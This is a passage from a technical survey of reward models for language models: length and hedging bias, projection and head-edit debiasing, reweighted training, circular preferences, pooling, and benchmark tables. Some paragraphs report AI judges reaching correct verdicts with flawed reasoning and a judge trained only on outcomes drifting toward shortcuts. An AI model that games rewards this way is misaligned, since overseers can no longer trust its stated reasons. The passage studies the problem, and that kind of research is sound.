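| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model favours long answers, while the newer ones penalise them. Fein's team attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length. Part of the penalty could be deserved, because the expanded answers may contain new mistakes or needless repetition.

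The correction in the last column removes a direction from the hidden states. The team averaged the hidden states of the long correct answers, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector $\mathbf{p}$. They replaced each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\mathbf{p}$. This brought the newer models' accuracy on long answers closer to their accuracy on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests its 83.7% came from length alone.

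The same method reduced a bias against hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the correction raised the share of cases in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one from 26.5% to 68.1%. The length correction lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it unchanged. The method could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing useful agreement or causing other losses.

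### Penalties, extra pairs and edits to the head

The simplest way to correct a preference for length is to subtract a fixed penalty for each word. The long false answer about the cat has seven more words than the correct one and scores 0.18 higher, so any penalty above about 0.026 per word would put the correct answer first. But the same penalty would lower the score of a correct answer that needs 50 extra words by about 1.3 points, enough to reduce odds of 3.7 to 1 in its favour to even odds. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing length corrections consistently raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench and lowered easy accuracy.

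Developers can also weaken the link between style and preference by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a feature such as length. *Patterning in Practice* cites a proof, in a simplified model, that adding ties makes a reward model rely less on false cues. In the example where judges chose the longer answer 65% of the time, adding as many ties as there are original pairs would lower that share to 57.5% and the length weight from 0.62 to 0.30.

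Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compared extra training with a direct edit to the head. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, they estimated a direction $\mathbf{C}$ along which the hidden states vary with that attribute. They then changed the head's weights $\mathbf{w}$ to

$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}-\lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{C}}{\mathbf{C}^{\top}\mathbf{C}}\,\mathbf{C}.$$

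At $\lambda=1$, the new weights have no component along $\mathbf{C}$. This is mathematically the same as removing a direction from the hidden states, as Fein's team did. The two teams estimate the direction differently, however. For each attribute, the BiasReducer team chose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

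Combined edits raised average hard accuracy on RM-Bench across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. From the same baseline, further training on counterfactual pairs, in which a rewrite changes one attribute of an answer, raised it to 54.5%, and a different way of building extra pairs from the existing data raised it to 56.8%. Even with the edits, average hard accuracy was below 50% in chat (44.8%), code (43.7%) and mathematics (48.0%). The team's three main benchmarks all focus on misleading style cues, so they cannot measure how much the edits reduce accuracy when style favours the better answer.

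### Reweighting the training pairs

*Patterning in Practice* reports what its method loses on easy comparisons. The method uses susceptibilities, which measure how much the expected loss on a set of test questions would change if one training pair counted for more. To estimate them, the team sampled many slightly different versions of a trained model's weights. If the versions with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The weight of training pair $j$ is

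$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi$ is the table of estimated susceptibilities, $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ its pseudo-inverse, $d\mu$ the desired change in the test losses and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. The team asked for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on hard comparisons, then retrained a nine-billion-parameter model on the reweighted pairs. They swapped the labels of pairs with negative weights, about 5% of the total.

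The next table gives the changes on RM-Bench in percentage points. The second version set a separate target for each subject. SteerRM is an earlier method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained model. Its figures come from a different reward model.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, one overall target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, separate targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
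| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |

With the overall target, hard accuracy in chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%. Normal accuracy hardly changed, so the method mainly reduced style bias without improving the model's judgment of content. In code, where normal accuracy was only 52.2%, hard accuracy stayed at about 29%. The separate targets avoided most of the loss on easy comparisons but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the overall target. The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so the gains may be smaller on other measures of style bias.

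### Judges trained to find the differences that matter

A generative reward model can compare two answers explicitly before choosing one. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between the answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, and extra length usually is not. The judge then writes criteria based on the material differences and applies them to both answers.

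During reinforcement learning, the judge earned a reward only if it picked the right answer, and the reward was larger when the differences it listed between the answers matched a reference list. A version rewarded only for the right choice learned to rely more on shortcuts. Its share of correct verdicts without matching reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and its average accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. With the full reward, the share was 5.1% and the accuracy was 76.1%. A large language model helped write the reference lists, so a match does not prove that a reason is sound.

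This judge did worse on ordinary chat pairs, which are easy for most reward models. It scored 89.4% on RewardBench's chat questions, compared with 99.2% for the scalar model InternLM2-7B-Reward. It also scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, well below the 92.8% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that the paper's comparison leaves out.

### When detail is a real merit

Detail sometimes makes an answer better, so removing every effect of style can remove useful evidence. A worked calculation gives a reader more to check than a bare result, and a full reply to a harmless question is better than a short refusal.

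In the reweighting experiment in *Patterning in Practice*, easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs, even though the longer answers were better because they answered the question. When the team restored the pairs' normal weight, the loss in easy accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain in hard accuracy remained. Deleting data also lowered accuracy in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, where filtering out pairs with a format bias substantially reduced accuracy on RewardBench and removed only part of the bias.

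Style can also help a reward model that cannot judge the content. If the longer answer is correct in 60% of everyday pairs, such a model would be right 60% of the time by choosing the longer answer and 50% of the time by guessing. This strategy does not raise accuracy on RM-Bench, which presents correct and wrong answers in each style equally often. Debiasing could therefore leave a model's average accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged while lowering its accuracy on everyday pairs.

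That advantage is likely to shrink when developers use the scores to train a language model, which can learn to lengthen wrong answers as easily as correct ones. BiasReducer trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of its reward models and, separately, with a version of that reward model whose head had been edited. Training with the original lengthened the average answer from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited version lengthened it only to 285. An AI judge rated the quality of the answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. With a Llama model, the edited version also led to shorter answers, and the quality ratings were almost equal.

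## What is lost when several qualities become one score

A single score is enough to rank every right answer above every wrong one if it reflects only correctness, for example by giving right answers a 1 and wrong answers a 0. When the same score must also reflect completeness, clarity, tone and safety, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one by being better in those other ways.

### When other qualities outweigh correctness

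In the simplest model, the score is a weighted sum. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $q_k$ be the answer's grade on another quality $k$, and let $w_c$ and $w_k$ be positive weights:

$$r=w_c\,c+\sum_k w_k\,q_k.$$

Now compare a right answer with a wrong one, and let $d_k$ be the amount by which the wrong answer is better on quality $k$. The right answer's margin is $w_c-\sum_k w_k d_k$, so the wrong answer scores higher exactly when

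$$\sum_k w_k\,d_k>w_c.$$

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime. The correct answer is just "No, 7 × 13." The incorrect one is a long, polite explanation that 91 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it.

| Quality | Weight | Right answer's grade | Wrong answer's grade | Wrong answer's weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.50 |
| Completeness | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
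| Clarity | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Score | | 2.45 | 2.70 | 0.25 |

The wrong answer wins by 0.25, although correctness has as much weight as any other quality. Because grades run from 0 to 1, the other three qualities can give a wrong answer an advantage of at most 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3, so a weight above 3 on correctness would prevent any wrong answer from outscoring a right one. That weight would not affect the ranking of two right answers, because it adds the same amount to both.

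In ordinary preference training, the labels determine $w_c$, the weight the reward model gives to correctness. When two answers differ only in correctness, their scores differ by $w_c$, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits this margin to the judges' log odds of choosing the right answer. A weight of 3 corresponds to judges who choose it 95% of the time, and a weight of 1.5 to judges who choose it 82% of the time. Pairs labelled by correctness alone favour the right answer even when the wrong one is more polished, so training on enough of them raises $w_c$ relative to the weights on other qualities.

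A scalar reward model can learn to trade correctness off against other qualities by adding them up, but it doesn't have to. A network could instead compute $c\,(1+q)$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$, which is never negative, measures the other qualities. Every wrong answer would then score 0, and the other qualities would affect only how correct answers rank against each other.

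Sometimes it isn't obvious which quality should matter more. Malik and colleagues faced this problem with the instruction-following questions in RewardBench 2, where a poor answer can satisfy a constraint that a good answer misses. They took all four answers to a question from the same language model, so that general quality would be roughly equal and the ranking would depend on the constraint.

### Weights that should depend on the question

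Correctness matters more in an answer about tax law than in a birthday poem. A reward model takes the question as input, so it can weight correctness and other qualities differently for different questions, but ordinary preference labels don't show what those weights should be.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of correctness and completeness. If the chosen answer to a question is better by 1 on each, and judges prefer it with log odds of 2, the two weights must add up to 2. Correctness and completeness weights of 2 and 0 fit this preference as well as 0 and 2, but the first pair ranks a right answer above a more complete wrong one, and the second ranks it below. More answers to the same question would help, but $n$ answers give at most $n-1$ independent differences. Recovering four weights for one question therefore takes at least five answers, even if the developer knows every answer's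 grade on each quality.

The developer usually doesn't know the grades, which makes the problem worse. Collect the weights in a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the grades in a vector $\mathbf{q}$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{q}=(M^{-\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}(M\mathbf{q}),$$

so a different set of qualities with different weights produces the same scores. Comparisons alone cannot tell the developer which part of a score is correctness.

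A reward model therefore has to generalise from other questions, and it can do so badly. For example, every pair might contain a right answer and a more pleasant wrong one. Judges might choose the right answer 88% of the time on factual questions, which make up a quarter of the data, and 27% of the time on the rest, where a small factual slip hardly matters. A model that fails to distinguish the two kinds of question would fit the overall rate of 42%, so it would score the wrong answer higher even on the factual questions.

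A correct preference label does not record the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a generative judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge declared both factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human critic chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Training that rewards only the final choice would give this judge full reward, even though its reason differed from the human's.

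Such mismatches were common in the team's tests. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did about 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The team also trained two small models as judges, rewarding them both for choosing the better answer and for matching the main points of human critiques, which contain information that the labels lack. On held-out data, these models chose the better answer more often than versions trained on the choice alone.

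### Preferences that run in a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot. In its smallest version, the network gives answer $i$ two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log odds that judges prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

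Swapping the answers reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two preference probabilities add to 1. If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Placing answers A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle of radius 1, with $a$ and $b$ as the coordinates, represents a cycle in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula equals the sine of the angle from each answer to the next, about 0.87, so the model predicts a 70% chance of each preference. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50%.

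The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and multiplies each pair's contribution by a weight computed from the question. The network still processes each answer only once, so comparing 16 answers takes 16 passes. A model that processes two answers together would need 120 passes, one for each possible pair of answers.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of circular preferences from UltraFeedback by changing which quality decided each comparison. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the three comparisons in a circle, so a scalar model could not have exceeded 67% on complete circles.

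If a cycle of preferences includes both correct and incorrect answers, the judges must have preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one at least once. A general preference model will reproduce that choice. A scalar model cannot represent a cycle, so its compromise may also reverse a different pair that the judges ranked correctly.

The general preference model's gains on ordinary test pairs were uneven. With an eight-billion-parameter backbone, its best version averaged 91.9% on RewardBench, compared with 90.6% for Bradley-Terry. On the reasoning questions, which come closest to testing correctness, the best version scored 96.40% and Bradley-Terry 96.47%. With a two-billion-parameter backbone, reasoning accuracy rose from 83.0% to as much as 88.6%. RewardBench compares only two answers per question, so the ability to represent circular preferences cannot directly explain that gain.

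Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a language model trained on one score will improve whichever quality the score is most sensitive to and neglect the others. Their method rescales each of the general preference model's components to the same variance within a group of answers before adding them up with weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, a model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 41.9% for the same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward.

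That result concerns general quality, and the components are still summed into one number per answer. Under the team's condition, an answer that excels on one quality and is worse on the rest is rejected when its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain, which is the additive condition again. The rescaling stops one component from dominating merely because its values are large, but it doesn't ensure that any component measures correctness, or that correctness outweighs the others combined.

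### Several equally correct answers

RewardBench 2 includes a set called Ties, with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. They also check whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

$$\min r_{\text{right}}-\max r_{\text{wrong}}>\max r_{\text{right}}-\min r_{\text{right}}.$$

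Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, "red" at 5.0, "green" at 4.6 and "indigo" at 3.9, and one wrong answer, "brown", at 3.5. The correct answers differ by up to 1.1 points, but "indigo" is only 0.4 above "brown". Reinforcement learning on these scores would favour "red" over "indigo" more strongly than "indigo" over "brown". A style bonus of more than 0.4 for "brown" would also put it above "indigo".

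A scalar model can handle ties by giving all the right answers the same score, and the Bradley-Terry loss leads to equal scores when judges split evenly. But developers often discard ties when they build preference pairs, which leaves the model with little evidence that two different answers are equally good.

Results on Ties depend heavily on the training data. Malik's team trained scalar reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two collections of preference pairs. The best model trained on one collection scored 62.4, the best trained on the other scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6. Among public models, the generative LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B scored 90.6 and the scalar INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 86.2. Writing out a judgment evidently doesn't guarantee good handling of ties, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored only 67.2.

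### Raters who want different things

A specialist may want a formula, while a beginner may want an explanation. Their disagreement can change how a reward model ranks answers without changing which answers are correct. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the group's preferences are circular even though no individual rater's are.

There are three answers and three types of rater. Type 1 always prefers the second answer to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. Each type chooses at random in the other comparisons. If type 1 makes up 30% of the raters and the others 35% each, the group's choices are:

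| Comparison | Share choosing the first-named answer |
|---|---|
| Answer 2 over answer 1 | 65.0% |
| Answer 1 over answer 3 | 67.5% |
| Answer 3 over answer 2 | 67.5% |

When every pair of answers gets the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. Suppose answer 1 wins 51.25% of its comparisons, answer 3 wins 50%, and answer 2 wins 48.75%. If answer 2 is right and answer 1 is wrong, the model ranks the right answer last, even though it wins 65% of its comparisons with answer 1. This can happen even when raters read everything carefully, though uneven attention can cause a similar reversal.

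Munos and colleagues propose learning a model of pairwise preferences and then training the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. In this example, the equilibrium returns answers 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and answer 3 with probability 30%. They regard this as fairer to a divided population than always returning answer 1. Representing the raters' disagreement this way is useful for matters of taste, but much less useful for questions with one right answer, such as arithmetic, because the model would give that answer only about a third of the time.

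Pairwise labels also don't show whether raters fall into groups with different preferences. If 60% of labels favour an answer, each rater might choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), cites a proof that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types of rater, which requires rankings of at least three answers. Such a ranking records several preferences from the same person. A developer who wants to know whether a group of raters consistently puts tone above accuracy therefore needs more than anonymous votes on separate pairs.

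### Separate scores for separate qualities

If raters grade correctness separately, the developer can see which answers they considered right and deliberately choose how much weight to give correctness. The HelpSteer datasets contain separate human grades for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model, predicts grades on several qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the question.

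This design has not given ArmoRM a clear lead on correctness. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that ArmoRM scored 61% on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, between two ordinary scalar models with 27 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56.6%) and DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (66.7%). The three models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separate grades.

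Separate scores still need a rule that combines them, because best-of-N sampling has to return one answer. A developer could rank answers by predicted correctness and use the other scores only to break ties. The accuracy of the correctness score then limits the ranking. If that score puts the correct answer first in 70% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, giving it more weight can't raise that percentage.

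### Distributions instead of single scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that predicts a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities that a language model gives to the number tokens. Training maximises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen answer is higher than a grade drawn independently for the rejected one:

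$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j),$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the grade distributions of the chosen and rejected answers.

A distribution over grades can distinguish an answer that is certain to be mediocre from one that is either excellent or badly wrong. Distributions can also represent circular preferences. Suppose answer A has grades 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B in five of nine combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. But the system scores each answer by the mean of its distribution, which is 5 for all three, so the final ranking loses the circular preference just as a scalar model's would.

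The method helped somewhat. When the team replaced the method's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 66.1% on Preference Proxy Evaluations' correctness questions, slightly below DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model.

Adding labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad raised correctness accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points at all four model sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 67.3%. Unlike comparisons, these labels give evidence about absolute quality. On GPQA, every version scored between 55.9% and 59.0%.

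### Criteria in order of priority

Developers can also decide in advance which quality takes precedence. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered 100 questions using retrieved passages, which sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. An AI judge labelled each answer, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preference pairs.

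When the passages contained the evidence, the rule ranked two answers by the first criterion on which they differed, in this order: whether they attempted a reply, faithfulness to the passages, correctness, and completeness. When the evidence was missing, the rule ranked an answer that declined to reply above one that attempted a reply.

One number can represent such an order. Treat each criterion as pass or fail and write

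$$r=8\,t+4\,f+2\,c+k,$$

where $t$, $f$, $c$ and $k$ are 1 if the answer attempts a reply, is faithful, is correct and is complete. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones, so no combination of lower criteria can outweigh a higher one. This is the large-weight condition applied at every level.

The order can put a wrong answer above a right one because faithfulness comes before correctness. A complete, faithful but wrong answer scores 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, while a complete, right answer that the passages don't support scores 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. That ranking may be sensible in law, where a reader needs to check the source, but a test of correctness would count it as an error.

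Training raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a language model used as a reward model, from 59.3% to 84.9% on the legal pairs. Most of the gain came from rewriting answers so that length no longer indicated which one was preferred. Without that step, training on the same combination of legal and general data raised accuracy to only 66.0%. Correctness determined the preferred answer in only 56 of the 1,220 original pairs, and in seven of the 280 used for validation and testing, so the 84.9% mainly measures how well the model scores the choice of whether to answer.

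Two tests on American law give more direct evidence about correctness. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. The untrained model answered "yes" almost every time, while the trained model was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. On 117 bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. Franzone and colleagues did not compare their ordered labels with ordinary overall preferences, so their results don't show that the order itself caused the improvement.

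### How well scalar models adapt to the question

If a single score forced a model to weigh qualities the same way for every request, scalar models should do badly when the request changes which answer is best. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in style, such as formality, length and technical detail. They had language models write a request that each answer fits best, plus two paraphrases of that request. In one set, which defines armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition favours a short, formal answer, and a request for a talk to teenagers favours a long, casual one.

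| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | generative | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, used as a verifier | generative | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.38% | 31.07% | 58.76% |

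The trained scalar model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 configurations tested, but it led the much larger generative judge by only 0.2 points, and the judge did slightly better on best-of-4. The scalar model's advantage in consistency was far larger. Its pairwise accuracy was well above chance, so it changes how it ranks the same answers to suit the request, but it still failed to pick the best answer about half the time.

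*RMGAP* weakens the claim that one score cannot adapt to different preferences, but it doesn't test whether a reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness and varied only their style. They did not test ArmoRM or a general preference model, so the results favour scalar models only over the generative and implicit models they tested.

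### Which losses come from the single number

A reward model that outputs one number cannot represent circular preferences, disagreement between groups of raters, or the difference between a safe answer and a gamble with the same average grade. The score also doesn't show which quality produced it. The model can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones when its labels consistently do so, because one number is enough to separate correct from incorrect. But when the raters' choices form a circle, the score can reverse a pair that most of them ranked correctly.

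The model's training target, rather than its single score, causes the low weight on correctness, the arbitrary gaps between equally right answers, and much of the confusion over which quality matters for which question. A richer output would not correct these problems by itself. If raters choose the polite wrong answer about 91 over the curt right one 56% of the time, a general preference model that fits their choices perfectly will also predict 56%.

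## How the score is read from the network

For a 400-token answer, a reward model's backbone may produce 400 hidden states. Pooling reduces them to one vector, and a linear head computes the score using only that vector's component along its weights. Either step can discard evidence of an error, even though a single number is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How far a linear head can separate two answers

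Let $\mathbf{h}_c$ and $\mathbf{h}_w$ be the pooled hidden states of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. The head's constant $b$ cancels in the margin, which leaves

$$m=\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_w)=\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_w\|\cos\theta\;\le\;\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_w\|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the head's weight vector and the difference of the two hidden states. Suppose that replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" moves the pooled vector by a distance of 0.05, and that $\mathbf{w}$ has length 2. The margin is then at most 0.1, which means a 52.5% chance that a judge prefers the correct answer. A margin of 2 would need a weight vector of length 40, and that vector would also multiply the effect of every other difference by 20.

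A margin of 0.1 still counts as a success on a benchmark, because only its sign matters. The trouble starts when the answers also differ in style. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the shift in the pooled vector from correcting the fact, with length 0.05, and let $\mathbf{s}$ be the shift from the wrong answer's more elaborate style, with length 1. If the shifts simply add, the correct answer scores higher only when

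$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{f}>\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{s}.$$

Lengthening $\mathbf{w}$ scales both sides by the same factor, so only its direction matters. The left side is at most $0.05\,\|\mathbf{w}\|$, so the cosine between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ must be below 0.05. The head must therefore be almost perpendicular to the style difference or point away from it.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually that close to perpendicular, but trained heads are not random. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) estimated directions for several qualities from contrasting texts and compared them with the head of a 2024 Skywork reward model. The cosine was 0.32 for verbosity, 0.26 for confidence and 0.34 for agreement. In the example above, a cosine of 0.32 would give the style difference at least six times the effect of the factual one. These directions are rough estimates. Hedging is roughly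 the opposite of confidence but also had a positive cosine, 0.25, so the estimated directions probably share some other feature.

Nadaf also found that the size of that model's margins on RewardBench pairs, ignoring sign, averaged 4.5 for correctness pairs and 9.4 for safety pairs. The correctness margins may be smaller because reasoning pairs have unusually similar hidden states, as Xie and colleagues found. However, margins would also be smaller if the difference between the hidden states were closer to perpendicular to the head's weight vector.

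### How one update changes other scores

The same inner products determine how training on one pair affects answers the model has never seen. Suppose a developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ changes the head to

$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}+\eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_r).$$

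An unseen answer has some hidden state $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, which the step does not affect. Its score changes by $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\top}(\mathbf{w}'-\mathbf{w})$, so

$$\Delta r=\eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\;\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_r).$$

Razin and colleagues derive this equation and conclude that the unseen answer's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's hidden state than with the rejected answer's. The answer's words affect the score only through the hidden states.

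For an unseen correctness pair, subtracting the two changes gives

$$\Delta\bar m=\eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\;(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_c-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_w)^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_r).$$

The update helps on a new pair only if the difference between the hidden states of its right and wrong answers points in a similar direction to the difference in the training pair. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, for length, correctness in physics and correctness in cricket. In the training pair, the right answer is longer and has the physics right, so the difference is $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$. In the unseen pair, the right answer is shorter and has the cricket right, so the difference is $(-1,\,0,\,0.1)$. The inner product is −1, so training on the correctly labelled physics pair lowers the right cricket answer's margin. If the backbone represented correctness in both subjects along one shared coordinate,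 the inner product would still be −0.99, because length would dominate until other training pairs cancelled its effect.

In full fine-tuning, the hidden states move as well. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of an answer's hidden state with respect to the backbone's weights. If the head and the backbone have the same learning rate, then for a small step

$$\Delta r\approx\eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\left[\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_r)+\mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar J\,(J_c-J_r)^{\top}\mathbf{w}\right].$$

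The second term depends on the network's architecture and is hard to interpret. Because of this term, training can move the hidden states of right and wrong answers apart even when they start close together. The finished reward model's margin is therefore limited by the distance between those states after training, not by their distance in the original language model. Razin's team argue that changes to the backbone do not cancel the effects in the simpler equation, because their experiments trained all the weights and the results still matched its predictions. This evidence is indirect, since they did not measure the second term.

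### Last-token, mean and attention pooling

Suppose two answers have the same number of tokens, $T$, and first differ at token $t$. In a model where each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, the hidden states before $t$ are identical. Let $\boldsymbol\delta_k$ be the difference between the hidden states at token $k$. The pooled difference is then

$$\boldsymbol\delta_T\ \text{ for last-token pooling},\qquad \frac1T\sum_{k=t}^{T}\boldsymbol\delta_k\ \text{ for mean pooling}.$$

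Last-token pooling can reflect an error in the score only if the backbone carries evidence of it to the end of the answer. Mean pooling includes the evidence wherever it occurs but dilutes it. If an error changes only ten of 400 hidden states, averaging shrinks its effect by a factor of 40.

Attention pooling is a weighted average with learned weights:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sum_k\beta_k\mathbf{h}_k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{e^{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j}}.$$

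For one of 400 tokens to receive half of the total weight, its $\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_k$ must exceed that of the others by about 6. The method can therefore pick out an error only if the backbone already produces an $\mathbf{h}_k$ for that token whose product with $\mathbf{a}$ is unusually large.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, compared last-token and mean pooling in reward models trained on the same set of about 40,500 human preference pairs, with the same loss and the same small neural network as the head. They also tested their own design, AdaJudge, which adds two or three transformer layers after the backbone, applies all three kinds of pooling, and combines the resulting scores with weights that depend on the question and answer.

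The table shows RM-Bench accuracy in percent. The last two columns show estimates of each model's content advantage and style bias, calculated with the same rough method as for the Skywork models.

| Backbone | Design | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Content ($c$) | Style ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | mean | 79.4 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 54.7 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
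| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | last token | 93.6 | 74.3 | 35.0 | 67.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | mean | 91.5 | 75.3 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 91.9 | 76.7 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | mean | 86.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
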